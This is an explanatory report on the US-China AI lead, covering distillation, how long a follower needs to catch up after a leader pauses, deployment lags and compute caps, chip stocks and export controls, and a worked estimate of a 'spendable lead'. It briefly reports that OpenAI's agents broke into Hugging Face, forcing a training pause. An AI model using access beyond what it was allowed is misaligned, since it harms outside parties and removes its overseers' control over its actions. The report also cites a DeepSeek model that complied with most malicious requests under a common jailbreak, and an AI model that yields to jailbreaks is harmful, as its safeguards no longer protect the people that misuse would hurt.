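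Chinese developers have also made advances that others copy, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with two of them. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about the text it has read so far, so long texts take less memory to process. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the answers that beat the group's average. It saves compute because it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good each answer should be. Two American organizations, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, have used GRPO to train reasoning models. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, though it offers no proof.

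A shortage of compute gives developers a strong reason to look for such savings. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June, LongCat 2.0 was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, an AI model marketplace.

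Still, Transformers and reasoning models, which brought much larger gains, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI expects developers with more compute to keep finding at least as many new methods, because they can run more experiments.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's data puts the American lead at 26 ECI points in September 2023 and three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

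R1 appeared four months after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models work, so DeepSeek knew what to aim for. It also had GRPO, its own reinforcement learning method. According to the American agencies, it had been distilling American models since late 2024. It may also have tuned R1 to public tests. Any of these could have produced the same jump in scores. The agencies' list of models they say DeepSeek copied does little to identify the cause, because everything on it except some versions of GPT-4 came out after R1 and could have contributed only to DeepSeek's later versions.

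By November 2025 the lead had grown back to about nine points, although the alleged campaigns continued throughout the year. Distillation therefore wasn't enough to keep the gap closed, but the gap might have grown more without it.

The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results, but only the follower can do this with its own data. Outsiders could compare the dates and subjects of the copied exchanges with later gains. If a model improves mainly at coding soon after its developer collects coding answers, copying is a likely cause. The crackdown offers another test, because developers that depended on distillation should slow down most. But the new chip rules, which took effect on November 19, could also slow developers, so researchers would have to compare companies that lost access to Claude with companies that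 lost access to chips.

Private tests written after a model's release can reveal whether it was tuned to benchmarks. Independent teams can check a follower's research by applying its published methods to data that contains no answers from American models. It is harder to isolate how much a follower gains from knowing the right direction. The best comparison would be with developers who saw a model announced but had no chance to copy it, such as the academics who built the rival to AlphaFold 2.

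### What secrecy costs

A leader that wants to keep its lead should first protect its weights, because losing them would shrink the lead most at once and protecting them hardly limits what it can publish. Keeping models in-house prevents distillation, but it also prevents most outside researchers from testing them for dangerous behavior. Secretly degrading answers could mislead the same researchers, so the American agencies recommend telling legitimate testers about any changes.

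Safety methods spread partly through the same papers and people as capabilities. Distillation can transfer a model's skills, but Anthropic reports that the protections against misuse don't carry over. CAISI found that a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking method was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. If a leader kept its safety research secret, whoever caught up would be more likely to do so with an unsafe system.

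Some safety research also makes models more capable. Publishing a better way to train models to follow instructions helps rivals build better products and shrinks the leader's lead. Tests for deception and methods for monitoring AI agents help rivals much less, so a leader can publish them while keeping its training methods secret.

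## How long a follower needs to catch up after the leader pauses

Once the leader pauses, a follower that copies it has less to copy, which lengthens the catch-up time. But the follower may also have AI that speeds up its own research, which would shorten that time. A leader planning a pause therefore can't assume that the follower will keep its recent pace.

### One lag, three catch-up times

During a full pause the leader's capability stays where it is, and the follower has to cover the gap, G, through its own progress. If w(s) is the follower's pace s months into the pause, the catch-up time c is the number for which

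∫ w(s) ds = G, from s = 0 to s = c

At a constant pace, c is again the gap divided by the pace. The table applies this to the two developers who were six steps apart, with a lag of six months in every row:

| What happens to the follower during the pause | Its pace | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| It continues as before | 1 step a month | 6 months |
| It slows down, because half of its progress depended on the leader's new output | 0.5 steps a month | 12 months |
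| It speeds up, because its own AI doubles its pace | 2 steps a month | 3 months |

More generally, suppose both developers were moving at the same speed before the pause. If a share *d* of the follower's progress depended on the leader's new output, and the follower's own AI makes the rest of its progress *k* times faster, then

catch-up time = lag / (k × (1 − d))

If *d* is one half and *k* is 2, the effects cancel and the follower again needs six months. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests that a *k* of 2 is realistic, at least for a company with as much computing power as Anthropic. *d* is much less certain.

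### What the follower can still copy

After the leader pauses, the follower can still distill models that the leader has already released, and it may have papers and answers that it hasn't used yet. Suppose the leader's public model is at step 10, its unreleased model is at step 12, and the follower starts at step 6. The follower gains two steps a month while it has a better public model to copy, and half a step a month on its own.

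The follower matches the public model after two months. The other two steps take four more months, so it matches the unreleased model after six. Public scores would show a tie after two months, although the leader could stay paused for another four.

If the leader released the step-12 model at the start of the pause, the follower could reach step 12 in three months by copying it. A leader that stops training but keeps releasing the models it has can therefore cut its own pause in half. The simplest measure that AI Futures Project proposes for the United States carries this risk because it would make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would stop training but still let distillers collect plenty of answers.

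### Would an American pause slow China down?

The essay *America First* (August 2026) begins by noting that the same people sometimes claim both that the United States can't slow down alone, because China would overtake it, and that Chinese models improve by copying American ones. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty.

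The essay acknowledges that this is speculation without much evidence. It says the missing number is how much of any non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models. That is close to what *d* represents in the formula.

AI Futures Project estimates a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. If *k* is 1, these estimates imply that *d* is roughly between one third and two thirds, though this range only restates the group's guesses in another form. With *d* at one half, Moonshot would have needed 10.6 months from July 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, instead of the 5.3 months on its trend line.

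The AI 2040 alignment roadmap makes a narrower version of the argument, in which a country with poor security loses almost nothing by slowing down early because its rival's progress depends mainly on leaks. AI Futures Project adds that if American companies race to superhuman AI with their present security, China could have it right after they do. Slowing down while improving security might even give the United States a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI.

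The case is much weaker for a single company. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI didn't, Moonshot could keep copying OpenAI's models and would hardly slow down. OpenAI depends little on Anthropic's output, so its *d* is presumably close to zero. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, objects to a stop by the leading companies on the grounds that the trailing companies would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. The AI startup Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

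Measuring *d* while the leader is still advancing can also overstate how much a follower would slow down after a pause. Followers may be able to do the work themselves but copy because it takes fewer resources. When there is nothing new to copy, they can move people and chips to their own research. A developer that got half of its progress from American models might then slow down by only a quarter, and its catch-up time would be 8 months instead of 12.

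A pause could also work better than the formula suggests. AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down as well, since it too wants AI development to be safe. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

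### What companies mean by a pause

The leader in these examples stops all work, but real and proposed pauses stop only some of it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) distinguishes a company that stops all frontier training runs from one that also stops small experiments aimed at making models more capable. In the first case, researchers can keep finding better methods, which the company can use as soon as it resumes training.

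Other proposals restrict research without stopping any training run. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare three of them:

- A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into research on more capable models.
- A deployment lag makes researchers work with models that are at least a certain number of months old.
- A freeze sets a capability level and bars researchers from using any model above it.

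A cap slows progress immediately, while lags and freezes have a larger effect over the long term. The post therefore recommends combining them if that is politically feasible, and slightly prefers the cap if not.

OpenAI had to pause training for two weeks for safety reasons after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed at least one leading company, OpenAI, by weeks to months. He argues that a slower pace may add little or no delay overall if it prevents such failures.

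Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

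Anthropic is experimenting with a short deployment lag, waiting 14 days before it uses new models in capabilities research. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it.

### Six weeks in the race, two or three days in the forecast

Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

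The estimate is low because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and use them to look for better methods, so the training run that starts in January can be better than the one planned for November. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the research itself. The table compares the AI Futures Project's estimates for these measures and for a compute cap.

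| Measure | What continues | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Research with the newest models | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model in capabilities research | Research with the previous model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | Research with the previous model | About 2 months and about 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
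| Cap of 15 percent on computing power for capabilities research | Research on a smaller scale | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

Larsen and Dean (2026) give the last estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and describe it as rough. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, so capping that share at 15 percent would cut the computing power for this research by more than three quarters.

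A simple calculation shows why a wait costs less than its own length at first and adds up over time. Suppose each new model makes research *m* times faster than the last one did. During a wait of X days, researchers using the old model get through X/m days' worth of the work they could have done with the new one, so

time lost per wait = X × (1 − 1/m)

If each model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days, and waits across six generations of models delay it by 42 days. If each model speeds up research by only 20 percent, each wait delays progress by a little over two days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies six generations by 14 days to get an 84-day delay, deliberately assuming that nobody makes progress during the waits. He considers even that delay hopelessly inadequate.

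Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would add 37 days to the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a later milestone than the two in the table. Both this estimate and Lifland's use AI Futures Project's latest model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The same formula can convert the estimate for the pretraining delay into a research speedup, although AI Futures Project's model works differently. A loss of two to three days out of 42 corresponds to a new model that would have made research only 5 to 8 percent faster during those six weeks. If the next model would double the speed of research, the loss would be three weeks. If the next model were itself the dangerous one, the loss would be nearly the full six weeks.

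AI Futures Project's estimates for the waits rest on generous assumptions. The 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, while Anthropic would have to keep its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration. Lifland stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions. They also come from a group that expects AI to speed up research dramatically. If it doesn't, *m* stays close to 1 and waiting achieves little, but there is also less acceleration to slow down.

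How much a required wait delays the leader depends on when the wait begins. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, lists the first checkpoint, the final one or any sufficiently similar one as possible starting points. If the wait begins at an early checkpoint, most of a 14-day wait could be over before training ends. annawang prefers a rule that lets staff use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the company has registered that checkpoint's exact weights with an auditor.

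A long wait could also help followers if it applied only to the leader's own staff. AI Futures Project says a nine-month lag would give society time to respond, because the public would get models before the developer used them for AI research. But rivals could then use the leader's newest model in their research before the leader did. Applying the lag to customers as well avoids this.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since they are measuring different things. Anthropic's next model will come at least six weeks later than planned, and OpenAI could take first place in the meantime. But by the time AI can automate research, Anthropic may be only days behind where it would otherwise have been. In that case, Anthropic lost little time by delaying to protect the weights before the model exists, and the delay gives everyone two or three extra days to prepare for dangerous AI.

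A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that safety problems slowed OpenAI in the fall by about as much as Anthropic's delay. If so, the gap between the two companies has hardly changed.

### Pausing before or during the acceleration

In the example based on METR's figures, a leader that stops just before its pace jumps has the full six months before the follower catches up. If it stops a year after the jump, it has about three months if the follower sped up on the same day and 17 months if the follower never did. A leader that delays its pause is therefore relying on its speed-up staying private for a while.

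If the leader pauses while progress is accelerating, the follower can also catch up sooner than seems likely. Suppose the leader's pace had been doubling every six months when it stopped, and the follower retraces its path six months behind. After three months, the follower has covered only 41 percent of the gap. At its average pace so far, it would need another 4.2 months, but it keeps accelerating and catches up in three. As it nears the leader's level, it gains AI that speeds up its research, just as the leader's AI did. A leader that used the follower's average pace to forecast would lose its lead more than a month earlier than it expected.

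Pausing early also leaves the leader with less of its lead for later. If it uses two months of a six-month lead today, it has four left when AI starts to transform research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pausing and resuming before this critical period may give developers no more time during it, and possibly less, because progress could be faster afterward if chips and ideas pile up during the pause. Since nobody knows when the critical period will begin, the essay recommends limits that can be tightened or loosened, such as a cap that rises over time.

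The blogger Scott Alexander would keep the whole lead until late. In his fallback plan, careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then work on its safety and release it at the last moment before less careful companies overtake them. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for racing. Both tell the good side to go as fast as possible now in order to have room for good deeds later. (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the position that Alexander was attacking.)

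AI Futures Project also values extra time more when it comes later, at higher capability levels. It therefore sees a weakness in a constant compute cap, which adds most of the extra time at lower levels. But its members see several reasons to start slowing down early. A government that plans to wait may change its mind or notice too late that AI has reached the milestone it was waiting for, and early practice makes later slowdowns easier. If security is poor but improving, going slowly now may also leave more of the lead for later, because rivals have less to steal in the meantime.

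### Starting again

A leader that wants to stay ahead has to resume early enough to produce a better model before the follower catches up. If catching up takes six months and the next training run takes three, the leader has to start the run within three months of pausing, even if its safety work isn't finished. If it also stopped all research, it may need weeks of experiments before it can start the run.

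How much of its lead the leader can recover after a pause depends on what work it continued during the pause. annawang warns that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that developers can apply all at once when training resumes. AI Futures Project similarly notes that under its own proposal to put all computing power into serving customers, companies might generate training data in advance, and people would still find ways to run models more efficiently.

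Such a leader would resume with a jump in capabilities, which protects its lead but undoes part of the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better two years of steady progress are than a two-year pause followed by two years' worth of progress at once. If powerful models help a lot with alignment research, the jump is much worse, because researchers spend the pause working with weaker models and then have little time with the stronger ones.

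AI Impacts doubts that developers would catch up fully after a pause in the growth of training runs, because each advance helps produce the next. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress, because AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive.

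That is a serious objection to a long industry-wide pause, but it applies much less to one company that stops training for a few weeks and keeps selling its existing models. In Irving's version of a unilateral pause, the company also moves researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, so it would still have the people it needs to resume training.

Parrack is more optimistic about the United States as a whole. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If the American company had used up its entire lead, it would gain 0.9 months of the Chinese company's progress for every month of work, and after 6.7 months the Chinese company would again need six months to catch up. American companies often have no such advantage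 over each other, and a leader without one can't count on regaining the lead it gave up.

The decision to resume is hard to make in advance. Irving wants the pausing company to start again if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. He admits that the company would have to judge this from ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies tend not to act on. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Both plans require a forecast that includes the follower's unreleased models.

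## Chips and data centers as the lasting part of a lead

A leader that pauses training can keep adding chips and data centers while the follower catches up in model quality, and it will still have them when the pause ends. This is why many analysts regard models as the short-lived part of a lead and computing power as the lasting part. A rival can match a model in months, or have it immediately by stealing its weights, but chip factories and data centers take years to build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a building at one Huawei campus takes about two years to go from the start of its shell to full operation. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, adds that governments can control chips more easily than know-how because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain.

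### What more computing power buys

Developers use chips to train models, run experiments on new methods and run copies of finished models. Most of those copies serve customers, but some can work as researchers. Two developers with the same model can therefore have very different amounts of AI labor.

Suppose a leader has the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a follower has 250,000, and their models are identical. Both divide their chips in the same proportions, and each AI researcher needs two chips to run.

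| Use | Leader's chips | Follower's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Training and experiments | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Running AI researchers | 200,000 (100,000 researchers) | 50,000 (25,000 researchers) |

The leader has four times as many AI researchers as the follower, with the same number of chips per researcher for experiments. Its research probably won't go four times as fast, because large numbers of researchers working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast is close to a square-root rule, which would make the leader's research twice as fast. In six months it would do what takes the follower a year, so a leader that started level would be ahead again.

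Extra researchers help much less if they have no extra chips for experiments. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's commentary on its AI 2027 scenario, describes a model in which AI multiplies the pool of research talent by 1,000 and every AI matches the best human researchers, but progress becomes only 25 times as fast. The group concludes that even two to four times as much talent as the United States would not make up for China's shortage of chips.

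Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips also compounds, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. It compounds this way only while the algorithms stay private, and AI Futures Project thinks they leak constantly.

### Who has the chips

Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it can overstate or understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving users.

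Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). Quarterly sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will eventually slow to match it.

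Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Using the same customs data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Other estimates of China's share count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers what Chinese companies own, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers large installations by location.

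| China's share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented chips | Epoch AI |
| About 10% | Computing power that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | Epoch AI |
| About 14% | Everything Chinese developers can use, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad | ChinaTalk |
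| 15% | Performance of AI supercomputers located in China | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| 18% | Number of chips, however weak | 何 |

The 14 percent figure is the most relevant for comparing what two countries' developers can do, though it is also one of the least certain. With the American share at 72 percent, it implies an American advantage of about five to one, compared with seven to one using the 10 percent figure.

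Each American company has a much smaller share of AI chips than the country as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

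These figures are a poor guide to which company has the best model. Anthropic took first place on the ECI in June 2026, although it had probably been third in computing power six months earlier. Meta had almost as many chips as Anthropic, but its best model was well behind in September.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

National totals don't show how much computing power a country has in one place. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, since a building's cooling limits how much power its chips can draw. They estimated which chips were inside from the dates the buildings began operating and estimates of Huawei's sales.

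Cottier and Bye estimated that the Horinger site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or 3 to 12 percent if only the uncertainty about Horinger is counted. They searched for larger Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

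The same comparison can be made in years. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, the largest data center in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, a backward-looking lag of two years. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028. The largest data center had passed that level by February 2025, so the lag would then be about three years. An unconfirmed second phase with many more buildings could change this.

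Chinese developers are nevertheless getting more use out of Chinese chips. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware. By September 2026, DeepSeek was planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Epoch AI expects a new Horinger building with these chips to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and use 135 megawatts. At that rate, a one-gigawatt cluster would provide about 270,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now.

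Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Software remains an obstacle. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI calls the programming tools for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

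### Why the model lead is only months

A sevenfold advantage in training compute amounts to only six to nine months of growth at recent rates, so a national chip advantage of five or seven to one is roughly consistent with a lag of four to eight months. But no developer trains a model on all of a country's chips, so the match could be a coincidence.

AI Futures Project answers that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so a lead depends on how many chips one project can gather. In 2025 it estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the group's scenario, China starts concentrating its chips in 2026 and gathers 10 percent of the world's total in one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20 percent, so the American advantage is five to one between countries but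 only 1.5 to 2 to one between the leading projects. Under the effective-compute formula, the smaller advantage equals a lead of one to three months.

This explains how China could narrow the gap in the future better than it explains the present gap. By the group's own figures, OpenAI had five to ten times as many chips as DeepSeek, which is about the same as the ratio between the countries. Dividing up the chips therefore didn't make the contest between leading companies closer. Distillation and leaked methods probably did more to narrow the gap.

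Concentrating China's chips would also be hard, because its stock is a mixture of Huawei chips, several generations of Nvidia chips and rented machines abroad, and Horinger holds only about 3 percent of it. A government can more easily change what a company does with the chips it already has. If the follower in the example stopped serving customers, its chips for research would rise from 150,000 to 250,000, and the leader's advantage in research chips would fall from 4:1 to 2.4:1 without any new data centers.

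The market is also concentrating computing power among American companies. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

Lennart Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or sell them widely. Even American developers spend only a fraction of their computing power on training frontier models, so a Chinese developer can match one of those models by giving its training priority. Having fewer chips limits how many experiments a country can run, how many leading companies it can support and how many AI "workers"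 it can deploy. Heim estimates that the United States could deploy about ten times as many of these workers as China.

Heim expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025, but they did not do so on the ECI. The rest of his argument has held up better. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei is putting off foreign sales because it can't make enough chips for customers at home. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices may account for part of the difference.

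Heim's argument matters for a safety margin because two developers can tie on a benchmark even when one has ten times the other's research labor. The tie would not last long if both used their labor to improve their models.

### Export controls, smuggling and Chinese chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has tightened the rules several times. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers could still use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. They got them in four ways:

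| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | American sales licenses |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | Enforcement |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | Supplies of memory and chipmaking equipment |
| Rental from data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | Rules on remote access |

ChinaTalk considers the total accurate only to within an order of magnitude. A separate estimate, based on how many chips China's models need for training and use, gave nearly the same number.

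Smuggled chips are hard to count because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from court cases and press investigations, which cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adds an allowance for undetected cases. Its central estimate through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's total and roughly what SpaceXAI had. Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

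A single enforcement failure can matter more than years of smuggling. Heim describes how the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Together, the dies provide about as much computing power as 1 million H100s.

Rented chips are the largest source of China's computing power in ChinaTalk's count, and the least certain. As of May 2026, American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use distant data centers for large training runs. But Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia, which suggests that distance is not much of a barrier. If the American rules of November 2026 ended all remote access, China would lose more than a third of its usable computing power.

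Chinese factories can't quickly close a gap in computing power. Their main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power. Even if smuggling added ten times Huawei's domestic supply of this memory, Huawei's output would rise to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

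The United States could shrink its lead much faster by selling chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the sale would also roughly double the stock in ChinaTalk's estimate.

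Critics of the controls worry that the controls push China to become independent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips already running popular models and a shift toward models that need less computing power. The controls may well have sped up this work, but Huawei still makes so few chips that, for the next few years, the chips kept out of China outweigh the extra ones China makes because of the controls. AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and independence perhaps only in the late 2030s if enforcement is strict and covers chipmaking equipment.

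### How lasting the lead is

A lead in chips lasts only if the leader keeps buying them. The world's AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year, so about 70 percent of it is less than a year old. If American purchases stopped and China's stock grew at that rate, a sevenfold advantage would disappear in 20 months. That is still much longer than the lead in models, and China doesn't have nearly enough chips to grow that fast. But if a pause frightened off investors, the leader could lose part of its lead in chips as well.

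Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so a war or blockade there could stop most deliveries of new chips to everyone. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. In such a crisis, the United States would probably keep its advantage in installed chips.

A single company's lead is far less secure, because companies rent computing power from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), a direct competitor. That one contract added a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic had used at the end of 2025. An American company that paused could lose its advantage over a domestic rival just as quickly, especially if it gave up its own rental contracts to save money. The national advantage would be unaffected, but it would not help that company.

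Better algorithms could also make chips matter less. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rate that CNAS cites, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could match the leader's current model after 27 months without adding any chips. A lead in chips therefore can't keep a rival from reaching a given dangerous capability for long. A secret breakthrough by the follower would be worse for the leader, because one as valuable as reasoning models, which brought roughly a ninefold gain in efficiency, would almost cancel a tenfold disadvantage in chips.

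Chips improve safety only if the leader uses them for safety work. In the example, the leader has 600,000 chips for research and the follower has 150,000. If their models and methods are equally good, the leader could match the follower's capability research with 150,000 chips and use the other 450,000 for safety. It could do this every month without falling behind, whereas each month of a full pause shortens a calendar lead by a month. If the leader instead puts all 600,000 into capability research, its systems just become more powerful sooner.

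Some safety work can use only a limited number of chips because people have to check the results. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, but the estimate doesn't show how much of the research was about safety.

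## How much of a lead can be spent on safety

Spare chips let a leader do some safety work without falling behind, but a full pause still uses up calendar time. Before pausing, the leader has to work out its spendable lead, which is the time it can give up without being overtaken. The spendable lead can be much shorter than the published lag. In the example below, a lag of 5.3 months leaves a spendable lead of about two months.

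### Six steps from a lag to a spendable lead

The example begins on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. K3 scored 155.5 on the ECI, and Claude Mythos Preview, the best American model by that measure, scored about 161. The figures for unreleased models, the follower's pace during the pause, and the reserve are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Published lag | K3 is level with an American model from February | 5.3 |
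| 1. Choose the rival | American companies pause together, so Moonshot is the rival that matters | 5.3 |
| 2. Use the catch-up time | Moonshot is 5.5 points behind and gains 1.15 points a month | 4.8 |
| 3. Count unreleased models | The best American one is 5 points above Mythos Preview and Moonshot's is 2 points above K3, so the gap is 8.5 points | 7.4 |
| 4. Adjust the follower's pace | Its own AI makes Moonshot's research 1.5 times as fast, but it loses a quarter of its progress because it has nothing new to copy | 6.6 |
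| 5. Take a cautious value | The leader accepts a one-in-ten chance that Moonshot catches up sooner | 3.6 |
| 6. Keep a reserve | The leader holds back six weeks for work after the pause | 2.1 |

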